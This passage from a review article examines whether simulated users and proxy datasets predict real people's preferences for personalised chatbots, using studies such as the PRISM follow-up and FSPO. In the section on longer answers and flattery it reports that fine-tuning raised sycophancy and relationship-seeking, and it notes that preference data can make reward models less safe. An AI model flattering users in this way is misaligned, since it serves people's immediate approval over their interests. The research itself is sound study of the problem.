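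These results are good evidence that further training on such data can make a reward model less safe, but they don't show that personalisation is the cause. The largest losses more likely come from pooling opposite preferences, which gives a model contradictory labels, so training disrupts what it had learned without teaching it anything consistent. But the separate models, whose labels were consistent, still lost 10 points on Personalized Soups. RewardBench tests only how a reward model ranks responses, and Dong and colleagues did not measure whether a chatbot trained with these reward models would give more harmful answers.

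### Do simulated users rank methods as real users do?

A proxy dataset could exaggerate the benefits of personalisation and still show which method is best. One way to check this is to use the results of Xu and colleagues, who in October 2026 compared eight methods on two datasets with simulated users, PersonalLLM and HelpSteer2, and two where people made the choices, TL;DR and Chatbot Arena.

The paper's own method, PerSPL, starts from a few labelled comparisons per user, predicts how each user would judge many other responses, and trains on its most confident predictions. Its closest rivals are LoRe, which represents each user as a mixture of a few shared scoring rules, and MRM, which learns a starting model that a few choices can adapt to a new user. The table gives accuracy on users seen in training, with the standard deviation over five random seeds.

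| Dataset | Best population-wide model | LoRe | MRM | PerSPL | PerSPL's gain over the population-wide model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 88.8 ± 3.2 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 91.6 ± 0.6 | 95.7 ± 0.2 | 6.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | 67.0 ± 0.3 | 69.6 ± 0.8 | 70.7 ± 0.3 | 71.6 ± 0.3 | 4.6 |
| Reddit TL;DR (100 labels per user) | 64.5 ± 0.8 | 65.3 ± 1.5 | 70.0 ± 1.0 | 70.7 ± 1.2 | 6.2 |
| Chatbot Arena | 80.3 ± 1.4 | 81.3 ± 2.1 | 80.7 ± 1.4 | 83.0 ± 3.0 | 2.7 |

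The largest gain is on simulated users and the smallest on real ones, but the pattern is not consistent. TL;DR's annotators, who are real people, produced a larger gain than HelpSteer2's simulated users. The Chatbot Arena figure is imprecise because each run has 19 very active users. Together they have roughly 285 test comparisons, so 2.7 points is about eight comparisons.

The gain on simulated users also depends on how much researchers make those users differ. The simulated users in the table have weights drawn with a concentration parameter α of 0.1, and lowering α makes users less alike. When Xu and colleagues lowered α to 0.001 on PersonalLLM, PerSPL's gain rose from 6.9 to 11.4 points. On HelpSteer2, lowering α to 0.01 reduced the gain from 4.6 to 3.7. The size of a gain on simulated users is therefore weak evidence of how much real users would benefit.

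PerSPL ranks first on all four datasets, but the order of the other methods changes. LoRe beats MRM by 3 points on PersonalLLM but trails it by 1.1 on HelpSteer2 and 4.7 on TL;DR. On Chatbot Arena, LoRe leads by 0.6 points, which is well within the variation between runs. Choosing between the two based on PersonalLLM would therefore mean picking the worse method for TL;DR, although the difference was only 1.4 points for new TL;DR users.

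HelpSteer2 is a surprisingly good proxy for the two real datasets, TL;DR and Chatbot Arena, when ranking the eight methods. Its ranking is the same as TL;DR's and has a rank correlation of 0.95 with Chatbot Arena's. PersonalLLM's ranking has a rank correlation of 0.67 with each real dataset's.

Part of this agreement comes from differences between the methods' base models rather than between users. Two of the methods, VPL (Variational Preference Learning) and PAL, ran on GPT-2 and OPT-350M, both small, old language models, while the other six used a much stronger reward model with 8 billion parameters. VPL and PAL came last on every dataset except PersonalLLM, probably in large part because of their weaker models. Without them, HelpSteer2 still matches TL;DR exactly and has a correlation of 0.89 with Chatbot Arena, while PersonalLLM has a correlation of 0.77 with either real dataset. But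 six methods, some of them almost tied, are too few to establish that HelpSteer2 is the better proxy.

How a method is trained can matter as much as how it represents users. Xu and colleagues tested a version of PerSPL without its two additions, the guessed labels and a term that keeps scores comparable across prompts. This version has the same architecture as LoRe, but it scored 69.5% on TL;DR, compared with 65.3% for LoRe and 70.0% for MRM. LoRe's poor result may therefore be due more to its training than to any mismatch between its assumptions and real people.

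A method can beat a population-wide model without learning anything about individuals. On TL;DR, the best population-wide model was an existing reward model that Xu and colleagues did not train on the summaries, so some of PerSPL's 6.2-point gain could come from learning what good summaries have in common.

Eldagla and colleagues tested for disagreement between users in Community Alignment by splitting each user's scoring rule into a shared part and a personal part. Their model beat an existing reward model by 3 percentage points, but removing all the personal parts changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Almost all of the gain therefore came from better modelling of the annotators' shared preferences.

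They also predicted each user's choices with a rule fitted to someone else. On their simulated users, a person's own rule was about 40 points more accurate than another person's. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero. When the researchers planted a strong artificial preference in PRISM, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method could detect a strong preference in real data. It could still have missed preferences that were weaker or expressed in a different way.

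### Preferences that belong to a population

All of these measures compare users within one dataset, so they miss tastes that most of a dataset's users share but other people don't. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for such tastes in seven preference datasets. For each dataset, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between paired responses. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that breaks complicated data down into a few recognisable features. A language model described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". They then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

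Some preferences reversed between datasets. Informal language raised a response's win rate by 7 percentage points among Reddit users, who also liked jokes. PRISM's participants disliked an informal tone more than any other feature in the comparison, and favoured a neutral, formal one by 9 points. (The Reddit data here are from Stanford Human Preferences, a different collection from TL;DR.)

Suppose everyone on Reddit likes jokes and nobody in PRISM does. Neither dataset would contain contested pairs about jokes, so by Dong and colleagues' measures neither would need personalisation on this point, but a model trained on the Reddit data would annoy PRISM's participants. A proxy can therefore fail because it represents the wrong population, even if it contains a realistic amount of disagreement.

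The reversal may be due to differences in context as well as differences between users. Someone who enjoys a joke on Reddit may not want one in an answer about abortion, a subject that came up in PRISM. Movva and colleagues can't separate these explanations because the datasets they compare differ in users, topics and responses. Either way, a preference measured in one dataset may not hold in another.

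The candidate responses also affect which features the method finds. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about values, but PRISM's responses differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model answered at all. Community Alignment's responses were deliberately varied and differed more in content.

Movva and colleagues also found that real preferences can make a reward model less safe. In Chatbot Arena users' votes, refusing lowered a response's win rate by 31 points. A reward model trained on these votes scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores 25%. Reversing the labels on 1,000 of the pairs where a refusal had lost to an unsafe answer raised this score to 46.2% without lowering the score on the rest of the test. The votes were pooled across users, so a model can become less safe even without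 personalisation.

In Community Alignment, the feature that divided annotators most, by a wide margin, was the use of paragraphs instead of bullet points. Paragraphs lowered a response's win rate by 48 points overall, yet an estimated 18% of annotators preferred them. Adjusting the preference model to each annotator's taste on this feature alone raised its AUC, a measure of how well it separates preferred from rejected responses, by up to 1.1% after 16 conversations per person.

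Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable gain from personalisation in the same dataset, but this is compatible with Movva and colleagues' result. Movva and colleagues estimated one number per annotator, for a difference they already knew to be large. Eldagla and colleagues' method had to learn both which differences mattered and where each person stood on them, which is harder with the same number of choices. Real users do disagree in ways a model can learn, but the gain measured here is tiny compared with the 37 points that separate the best personalised method from the population-wide model on Personalized Soups.

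## Do results obtained on proxies hold for real people?

Writing answers that people like is a different task from predicting recorded choices. To test it, researchers need people who first supply their own preferences and then judge the answers a personalised model writes for them. In the few studies that have done this, people preferred the personalised models to ordinary ones. But the margins were smaller than with simulated users, and in the largest study most of the improvement came from training on everyone's preferences together.

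### The PRISM participants return

In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 people who had rated chatbot answers for PRISM almost two years earlier. The participants compared four models without knowing which was which:

- **Base model:** Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with no further training.
- **Pooled fine-tuning:** the base model after further training on all PRISM participants' choices together.
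- **Personalised fine-tuning:** the base model after training on the same choices, with information about who made each one.
- **Personalised prompting:** a Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters and written instructions describing the participant. Some participants' instructions contained only demographic details. Others also contained a profile that GPT-4o had written from the person's stated preferences, conversations and ratings.

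Both kinds of fine-tuning use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the fine-tuned model gives response y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) for the base model's probability. DPO replaces the score r(x, y) in the Bradley–Terry formula with

β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where β controls how far the model moves from the base model. Training then raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

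Personalised fine-tuning uses π(y | x, u) instead. It represents each user u by ten soft tokens, lists of numbers that the model processes like words placed before the prompt. Each participant's tokens are a weighted mix of components shared by all participants, so the model can apply what it learns from one person to another. Training also runs each comparison with a generic set of tokens to capture what participants have in common.

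Each participant completed four rounds: one on any topic, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered. In each round, they typed an opening prompt, read a response from each of the four models and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four side by side for at least two minutes, ranked and rated them, and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription.

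| Model | Share of first choices | Rating relative to base (0–100 scale) | Weekly price relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Base model | 22.0% | – | – |
| Personalised prompting | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

The odds behind these first choices imply that personalised fine-tuning would beat the base model in 59% of head-to-head comparisons, but would beat pooled fine-tuning in only 53%. The second margin is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054 after correction for multiple comparisons). After the longer conversations, participants did not rank either fine-tuned model first significantly more often than the other, although they rated the personalised one 1.5 points higher. Pooled fine-tuning achieved about three quarters of the personalised model's rating gain without any information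 about the user.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that most participants benefit from the same improvements, even in a group from 52 countries. They also point out that a model trained on pooled data can use the prompt for clues about what the person asking wants. The pooled model may therefore already be partly personalised. If so, the comparison understates how much individual tastes matter.

The comparison could also overstate the benefit of individual data. None of the four models used another participant's soft tokens, so the experiment can't separate the effect of learning someone's tastes from other differences between the two training methods.

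Participants also chose the response that felt most personalised to them. In 79.4% of rounds they chose their favourite response, and the prompted model, the only one with a written description of them, came last again. People seem to regard a response they like as personalised, so a study that asks users whether a response feels personalised may mostly measure how much they like it.

### Longer answers and more flattery

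Response length may explain much of the difference between the models. Opening responses averaged 355 characters for the fine-tuned models, 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose a response by 1.57. At that rate, the fine-tuned models' extra 49 characters would multiply their odds relative to the base model by about 1.25 (1.57^0.49). The actual figures were 1.31 for pooled fine-tuning and 1.46 for personalised fine-tuning. The prompted model's responses were 44 characters shorter than the base model's, which would multiply its odds by 0.82, and the actual figure was 0.80.

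By this rough calculation, length could account for nearly all of the prompted model's deficit, most of the pooled model's lead and a little over half of the personalised model's lead. Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern when they included length in their statistical models. Personalised fine-tuning still had a significant advantage over the base model, which they take as evidence that the soft tokens capture tastes beyond a preference for long answers. The prompted model's deficit in first choices and rankings was no longer significant, so its poor result is weak evidence that describing a user to a model makes its answers worse.

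Fine-tuning also changed how the models behaved. GPT-5.4 scored every conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. Fine-tuning raised sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking (acting like a friend) by 0.63 and specificity by 0.46. With length held constant, participants' ratings were 4.9 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking.

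If these associations are causal, greater specificity raised the fine-tuned models' ratings by about 2.2 points and greater sycophancy raised them by about 1.1. Specificity is a real improvement for users, but sycophancy may harm them over time. The experiment took 52 minutes on average, so it can't show whether people still like the flattery after months of use. With data from real users, a study measures the right people's preferences, but their immediate ratings are still a proxy for what serves them well.

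### Which kinds of personal data do people accept?

After the conversations, participants rated six ways of personalising a chatbot on usefulness, comfort and their sense of control. The table gives the average of the three ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the chatbot learns from | Kind of method | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions the user wrote | active | 76 |
| The user's ratings of answers | active | 73 |
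| Full chat history | passive | 64 |
| Demographic details | passive | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics | passive | 50 |
| Facial expressions and eye movements | passive | 36 |

In active methods, users deliberately tell the system what they like, while passive methods infer it from other information. Active methods averaged 74 and passive methods 53. People found passive methods more useful than comfortable. Chat history, for example, lost points mainly on autonomy and comfort.

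These attitudes matter for the choice of proxy because many persona datasets start from demographic details. In the experiment, answers from prompts with only demographic details had an average rating of 52, compared with 59 when the prompt added a summary of the person's preferences and 65 with personalised fine-tuning. Participants found the use of records of actual choices more acceptable and also liked the resulting answers more, at least with these small models.

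### GPT-4o takes the participants' place

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o standing in for each participant. They gave GPT-4o the person's demographic details, a description of their values and their own instructions for how an AI should behave, all from PRISM. The profiles were two years old, but 92% of participants agreed that their instructions still reflected what they wanted, so outdated instructions are unlikely to explain most of GPT-4o's errors.

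The researchers tried three versions. In the first, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations with the four models and ranked the models. In the second, it received only the topic and held its own conversations before ranking the models. The third was the same as the second except that GPT-4o started from the participant's real opening prompt.

| Source of the ranking | Correlation with people's overall preference for each model | Correct favourite | Agreement on pairs of models |
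|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading the real conversations | 0.99 | 40.1% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 0.98 | 32.3% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, starting from the real prompt | 0.95 | about 32% | about 55% |
| The participant's own ratings | – | 68.8% | 79% |
| Random guessing | – | 25% | 50% |

The last column converts Kendall's τ, the measure used in the paper, into the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, which is (1 + τ)/2.

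Comparing participants' rankings with their ratings measures how consistent they are. Everyone ranked the four models and rated them from 0 to 100, and the top-ranked model also had the highest rating in 68.8% of rounds. People gave both judgements within minutes, about the same conversations, so the mismatches come from hesitation, near-ties or inconsistent use of the scales rather than changing tastes. The 79% agreement on pairs is below the 90% that Dong and colleagues suggested as an upper limit for people.

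Behaviour was a much worse guide to people's stated preferences. The model a participant spoke to first or most was their favourite on an explicit measure in only about 30–39% of cases. A researcher who uses engagement as a proxy for preference would often pick the wrong model for a given person.

### Right on average, wrong for most people

A correlation of 0.98 and an accuracy of 32.3% may look contradictory, but a simple simulator can produce both. Suppose 100 people each have a favourite among four models: 32 prefer A, 28 prefer B, 22 prefer C and 18 prefer D. A simulator knows these totals but nothing about any individual, so it hands out 32 votes for A, 28 for B, 22 for C and 18 for D at random. Its overall ranking is perfect. For a randomly chosen person, the probability that the simulated favourite is the real one is

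0.32² + 0.28² + 0.22² + 0.18² ≈ 0.26.

The simulator is right for 26 of the 100 people, fewer than the 32 it would get right by always answering A. As He and colleagues put it, matching the consensus does not guarantee a faithful simulation of any individual.

GPT-4o did little better than this when it held its own conversations, with an accuracy of 32.3%. Always naming personalised fine-tuning would have been right about as often, since the odds in the human rankings imply that about a third of participants put that model first. Reading the real conversations raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 40.1%, but those transcripts include the participant's replies, which can reveal how well a conversation went.

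The high correlations are also weaker evidence than they look, because they come from only four models with fairly clear differences between them. GPT-4o's rankings were least reliable where the differences were small. When it read the real conversations, it ranked pooled fine-tuning above personalised fine-tuning, so a researcher relying on that version would have concluded that individual data made the model slightly worse.

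Position bias helps explain the errors about individuals. The researchers shuffled the order of the four models, so each position should win 25% of the time. Among people, the shares ranged from 23% to 29%. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the first model in the list best 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2%. Shuffling spreads this advantage evenly over the models, so it largely cancels out in the overall ranking, but not for a single participant, whose simulated favourite may be the model that came first.

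### Simulated users hold different conversations

Participants raised subjects that GPT-4o avoided or had no information about, including abortion, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and recent news. Given the same profiles and instructions, GPT-4o more often raised familiar policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Its conversations also varied much less from one simulated person to the next than the participants' conversations did. This difference was greatest for emotional wellbeing, where participants' conversations varied most.

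The simulated users also wrote differently from real people. On a 10-point scale of naturalness, people's messages averaged 7.3 and GPT-4o's 2.3, even though it was told to use a casual tone. GPT-4o also flattered the assistant more (3.4 against 1.2) and more often repeated details from its profile word for word (3.6 against 1.4).

The models under test responded to these differences. Their answers to simulated users were more sycophantic, more specific and much more opinionated than their answers to people. So even a perfect judge of the simulated conversations would be judging behaviour that real users don't see.

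Simulating the user also changed how user and model influenced each other. In real conversations, a more sycophantic message from the user tended to bring a more sycophantic reply, and vice versa, so flattery could build up on both sides. When a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model's next reply became slightly less so. A developer who used GPT-4o to simulate users when checking whether long conversations drift into mutual flattery could therefore miss it.

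Search researchers have also found that a language model can agree with people's judgements without behaving as they do. In *AutoSim* (2026), a language model's judgements of which passages are relevant agreed with those of human assessors, but its messages averaged 37.5 words against 12.8 for real users. The researchers tried telling the model to be terse, revising the prompt repeatedly, and giving it examples from real users, but a classifier could still distinguish simulated sessions from real ones with an AUC of at least 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing.

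Kirk and colleagues caution that they tested a common but simple approach, giving GPT-4o a written profile, and that newer simulators trained on real behaviour may do better. A stronger model alone may not be enough. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) cites an evaluation of 45 models in which even strong ones did not reliably simulate groups of people.

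The human results are also limited because the prompted models were small and the researchers did not optimise their prompts. They expect prompting to work better with frontier models, so the experiment is weak evidence about the memory features of commercial chatbots.

### What goes wrong with real chat histories

A personalised assistant often has to work out what a user is like from past conversations before it can adapt. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) divides this work into three stages and compares language models with human judges at each. Most of its material comes from WildChat.

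**Extracting facts about the user.** Llama-3.3-70B read each user's conversations and listed lasting attributes, such as "prefers bullet points" or "is a Java developer". Three annotators judged 1,983 attributes from 47 WildChat users and 30 simulated users. The share of attributes with problems was 22 percentage points higher for the real users than for the simulated ones. In over half of the doubtful cases, the model had generalised too far, such as deciding that someone "is learning French" after one request for a translation. In another 16%, it had mistaken the content of a task for a fact about the user, such as the work experience in a fictional cover letter.

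Simulated conversations probably make extraction easier because a model wrote them to express a profile. A real user, by contrast, may ask for a cover letter on behalf of a friend. But many extraction errors can be corrected. In a small test on 250 attributes, the researchers trained a classifier to flag doubtful ones and had the extraction model revise them, which raised the annotators' acceptance rate from 58% to over 90%.

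The researchers next paired the WildChat users' attributes with 41 prompts from LIMA, a general instruction dataset, and asked annotators and five language models which attributes were relevant to each prompt. Each annotator marked about 20% of the attributes as relevant, while the models marked 40–60%. One small model, for example, marked a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question.

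The models agreed with each other (κ = 0.60) more than the annotators agreed with each other (0.43), but agreement between models and annotators was only 0.30. Checking one language model against another would therefore have overstated how well the models matched the annotators.

The 20% figure depends on the borrowed prompts, because people's attributes are probably more relevant to their own questions. The researchers partly compensated by using Llama to remove combinations with fewer than two potentially relevant attributes. The gap between people and models is more reliable than either percentage because both judged the same pairs.

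Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each wrote a generic answer and a personalised one that used only attributes most annotators had considered relevant. The annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised answers equal to or worse than the generic ones. On average, they rated personalised answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly above neutral, and those from two open models below neutral.

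Language-model judges rated the personalised answers higher than people did. Several open models gave higher ratings to answers that mentioned a user's attribute outright, as in "Given your interest in machine learning...", although such mentions made almost no difference to the annotators' ratings. The models that wrote these phrases most often also tended to rate them highest as judges. This pattern is suggestive at best, since it comes from only five models, but a circular evaluation would hide this kind of error.

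The best judge's ratings correlated at only about 0.37 with the human ratings, but the annotators' own ratings correlated at just 0.33 with one another. The judges' weak agreement with the annotators is therefore partly due to how little people agree about what makes a good personalised answer.

The annotators were also third parties rather than the WildChat users themselves, so the study replaces the user's own score, r(x, y, u), with a stranger's opinion of what suits that user. This is reasonable for the first stage, because anyone can check whether a conversation supports a claim. It is much less reasonable for the last stage, because a user might like an answer that a stranger finds intrusive. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the user should ideally be the judge.

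### Personas that are too much alike

In the PRISM experiment, GPT-4o recovered the average but got individuals wrong. Personas can also fail in the opposite way, predicting many individual choices correctly but not reproducing the variety of the population. *The Persona Fidelity Gap* (2026) measured this using the Amazon product reviews of about 268,000 people. It placed each person in a mathematical space where people with similar preferences are close together, then placed language-model personas in the same space, some invented freely and others based on a real reviewer's history.

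The personas based on real histories ranked products with an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.85. But their coverage, roughly the share of real users who have a persona close to them, was only 4.6–9.4%. Personas within a group were also more alike than the matching real users, with an average similarity of 0.94 to 0.99 compared with 0.56 to 0.68, where 1 means identical preferences. Still, personas based on real histories were much closer to real people than freely invented ones, with one measure of the gap about 30 times smaller.

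When most people agree, a set of personas can predict choices accurately even if the personas barely differ. If eight in ten shoppers prefer a sturdy pan to a cheap one, ten copies of a persona that prefers the sturdy pan will predict 80% of their choices. They will be wrong about the two shoppers who prefer the cheap pan, who are the people for whom personalisation matters.

Adding more detail to a persona doesn't reliably solve this. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) tested personas on political opinions, moral dilemmas and the appeal of websites, and found that richer descriptions often made the personas less diverse. Both studies test the assumption behind many persona datasets, that different descriptions produce different tastes, though neither covers preferences between chatbot answers.

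### Methods that carried over from simulated users to people

Two studies give more favourable evidence. In both, researchers developed a method on simulated users and then found that real people preferred its answers to those of an ordinary model.

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, to adapt to a user after reading a few of that user's past choices. Its training data for general questions came from 1,500 personas. If a persona's description didn't settle a choice, GPT-4o picked an answer at random and added a matching detail to the description. The random choices were meant to make the personas less stereotypical, and the added details made them more consistent.

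In the human test, 50 people recruited online first chose between answers to nine questions. The FSPO model then used those choices to answer 11 new questions. Participants preferred its answers to the original model's 68.2% of the time, and to those of a version trained to imitate answers from the same dataset 72.3% of the time. The researchers matched the answers for length, format and number of viewpoints, so longer answers can't explain this result, though they might explain the one in the PRISM experiment.

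*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) also represents a user's score for an answer as a weighted sum, but of learned scoring rules instead of fixed attributes. The researchers learned these rules from 84 simulated users, each with two of 14 possible traits, such as a preference for short answers. For a new user, the method only has to estimate the weights, and it picks the comparisons between answers that would most reduce uncertainty about those weights.

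Twenty-eight volunteers tested the method. Each made 15 choices for the method to learn from, then 15 more between an ordinary GPT-4o answer and a personalised version. They chose the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). That interval is about twice as wide as it would be if all 420 choices were independent, which suggests that the method suited some volunteers much better than others.

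| Method | Win rate with simulated users | Win rate with real people | People and test comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSPO, against the original model | 82.6% | 68.2% | 50 people, 11 questions each |
| Reward factorisation, against unpersonalised answers | 83–85% | 67% | 28 people, 15 comparisons each |

In both cases, the margin above 50% was roughly half as large with real people. These results show that methods developed on simulated data can be useful, but that tests on simulated users can overstate how useful those methods are. The conditions also differed in other ways, so other researchers can't assume that their own margins would halve.

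Neither human test shows how much of the win rate came from personalisation. FSPO's simulated results include a population-wide model, which beat the original model 72.4% of the time. A similar model might have won many of the human comparisons too, but the participants didn't see one. The reward factorisation study also didn't test a population-wide model, so its method could have beaten GPT-4o by learning that nearly all the volunteers liked, say, more detail. In the PRISM experiment, which included this comparison, the win rate was 59% against the base model and 53% against pooled fine-tuning.

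Even so, individual data may have helped more in the FSPO study, because good answers to its questions depended more on personal taste. Singh and colleagues avoided questions about values and used ones such as "What should I do this weekend?", where a good answer for a parent may be useless to a student. PRISM's participants mostly discussed values and controversies, and many of them may have wanted the same kind of answer on those subjects, such as a balanced one.

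Both papers also report results on PRISM. FSPO predicted 82.8% of held-out choices in that dataset, compared with 61.7% for a population-wide method. This is hard to reconcile with Eldagla and colleagues' finding that a person's own scoring rule predicted PRISM choices no better than someone else's. Singh and colleagues describe the FSPO test in a single paragraph and don't give the number of users or explain how they separated training choices from test choices, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

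Shenfeld and colleagues needed many users to judge the same answers, which PRISM's design rules out, so they added judgements from language models playing personas. In these simulated judgements, answers that followed a participant's own written instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, real participants' first choices imply a win rate of about 44% for personalised prompting. Simulated judging may not explain these opposite results, because the two studies used different prompts and models, and GPT-4o also ranked prompting low when it stood in for Kirk and colleagues' participants. Still, the 61.9% figure measures simulated preferences, even though real people wrote the instructions.

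## When is a proxy good enough, and how can a study show it?

A simulated user can be wrong about many things and still help researchers pick the better of two methods. Balog and Zhai (2025) defend simulation this way in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, using search engines as an example. Researchers compare search engines on test collections, where assessors have marked which documents are relevant to each query. Nearly all of these collections miss some relevant documents, but the gaps tend to have little effect on how the engines rank against each other. *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (Balog and Zhai, 2025) adds that a perfect simulator would probably be as hard to build as an AI with general human-level abilities, so demanding perfection would rule out simulation.

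A proxy can rank methods reliably only if its errors affect them all about equally. If simulated users overrate every answer a little, the ranking stays the same, but if they overrate flattering answers, the method with the most flattering answers moves up.

### What does a simulated user have to get right?

In *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), Balog and Zhai judge a simulator by how well it serves its purpose. The ultimate test is whether it predicts how a system will perform with real users. A simulator used for evaluation mainly needs to identify the better system, and it can do that without closely resembling a person.

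*SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured how easily a classifier could tell the sessions of four simulated search-engine users from real ones, and how accurately each simulator ranked ten artificial search systems. Over 48 runs, the two measures were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.09). On one dataset, the simulator that was easiest to spot produced the most accurate ranking, while another that was slightly harder to spot clicked without regard to relevance and ranked the systems no better than chance. Clicking at realistic depths in the results was a better sign of accurate ranking (|r| = 0.43).

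The 48 runs come from only four simulators on two datasets, and the correct ranking came from relevance judgements instead of live users. Three of the simulators also took relevance into account when clicking, presumably using the same judgements, which would make it easier for them to agree with that ranking. Still, the results are a good reason not to accept people's inability to tell a simulator from a real user as evidence that it ranks methods correctly.

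A simulator can also rank systems correctly and still be badly wrong about how well people will do with them. *ChatBench* (2025) simulated people who answer questions with a chatbot's help. The simulated users made too few mistakes, so the simulator greatly overestimated people's accuracy until the researchers fine-tuned it on real conversations. Balog and Zhai call this the "superuser" effect. It is a particular problem for personalisation, because a tutor that adapts to beginners will look useless if the simulated beginners already know the answers.

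### Four claims and the evidence they need

Claims in papers on personalised alignment vary widely in strength, and a proxy that is good enough for one claim may be useless for another. The table lists four claims, from weakest to strongest, and the parts of a preference record (user, prompt, responses and judgement) that a researcher may replace for each.

| Claim | What a researcher may replace | Evidence needed |
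|---|---|---|
| The algorithm recovers known preferences | all four parts | tests on simulated users with known tastes, including tastes that break the algorithm's assumptions |
| The model follows a stated preference | the user and the prompts; the judgement too, if people have checked the judge | answers from the model under test, scored for both the preference and accuracy |
| One method beats another on average | most of the judgements | a random sample of both methods' answers, judged by real users from the intended population |
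| The model serves this person better | nothing in the final test | the person's own blind choices between answers to their own prompts |

Invented users are better than real ones for testing whether an algorithm recovers preferences, because researchers know exactly what the invented users prefer. The test is only demanding if some of those users don't fit the algorithm's formula. For example, an algorithm that scores answers by a weighted sum of features such as length should also be tested on users who like medium-length answers, because such a sum can't peak at a medium length.

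When a preference is stated as an instruction, it can replace the user because the instruction defines success. The judge still needs to be checked against people. If the instruction is about length, for example, people could mark a few hundred answers as too short, about right or too long for it, and the researcher could compare their labels with the judge's. Borrowed prompts are fine if they cover the kinds of request for which the researcher claims success.

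Whether one method beats another on average can depend on who is in the population. Kang (2025), in *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking*, proves that replacing people with personas is just a change of population, like moving a test from New York to Jakarta, if and only if two conditions hold. The method being tuned must receive only the overall score, with no individual reactions, and the score must depend only on what was submitted, not on which method produced it.

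This makes a persona benchmark a legitimate test, but a method that wins with personas can still lose with human users. Kang also derives how many persona evaluations are needed to tell two methods apart. Additional evaluations measure the persona population more precisely but don't make it more like the human one. The proof also doesn't directly cover methods that learn from each persona's own choices, because they receive more than the overall score.

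Only a person's own judgements can show that a model serves them better, and even those are weak evidence. If someone prefers the personalised answer in 14 of 20 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for their true preference rate is about 48% to 85%. A study can more realistically show that users benefit on average and estimate how much the benefit varies between them.

Studies also need a realistic ceiling for the accuracy of individual predictions, such as how consistently people repeat their own answers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska et al., 2026) describes an experiment that simulated 1,000 people from long interviews. The simulations reproduced participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Reporting accuracy this way separates a simulator's errors from people's inconsistency.

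### Controls that can undermine a claim of personalisation

Suppose users prefer a personalised model to its base model in 65% of comparisons. The personalised model may have learned their individual tastes, or it may have become better for everyone. Several controls can help tell these explanations apart, and most need only data the researchers already have.

A study can check whether personalisation itself helped by training a population-wide model from the same base, on the same choices and with the same settings, and having the same users compare it with the personalised model. If the personalised model wins only about half the time, the original 65% came from general improvement. This test needs many comparisons because the difference is often small. Detecting a true win rate of 53%, the figure implied by the PRISM-X experiment, with 80% probability takes about 2,200 independent comparisons.

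A study can compare the personalised method with a **plain preference prompt**, a short description of each user that is written from the same data and placed before the base model's prompts. If the prompt works equally well, users may still benefit from personalisation, but the new method adds nothing beyond what the description provides.

**Another user's data.** Fit the method to user v and test it on user u's held-out choices. Write A(v, u) for the resulting accuracy. The quantity of interest is

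the average over users u of [A(u, u) − the average of A(v, u) over other users v].

A study can compare how accurately a model predicts a user's choices when given that user's own data and when given another user's. Every user should supply the same number of choices, or the comparison will partly measure the amount of data. A difference near zero means the model has learned nothing specific to the person. A positive difference is not enough to show that personalisation helps, because another user's data can lower accuracy even when the user's own data doesn't raise it. If accuracy is 70% with a user's own data, 62% with someone else's and 70% with the population-wide model, there is no reason to store individual users' data. For written answers, a study can generate one answer from the user's own data and one from another user's, and ask the user to choose between them.

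A study can have all users judge the same responses to some prompts, and keep those prompts out of training. This prevents a model from succeeding by recognising text written for a persona. If the personalised model does no better than predicting the majority's choice on pairs that divide users, its advantage elsewhere probably came from the topics or the responses. Having users judge some pairs again a week later shows how much of their disagreement is stable, which limits how much personalisation can help.

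**Length.** Record how much longer the personalised answer is in each comparison, in hundreds of characters (d), and fit

P(personalised answer wins) = σ(a + b·d).

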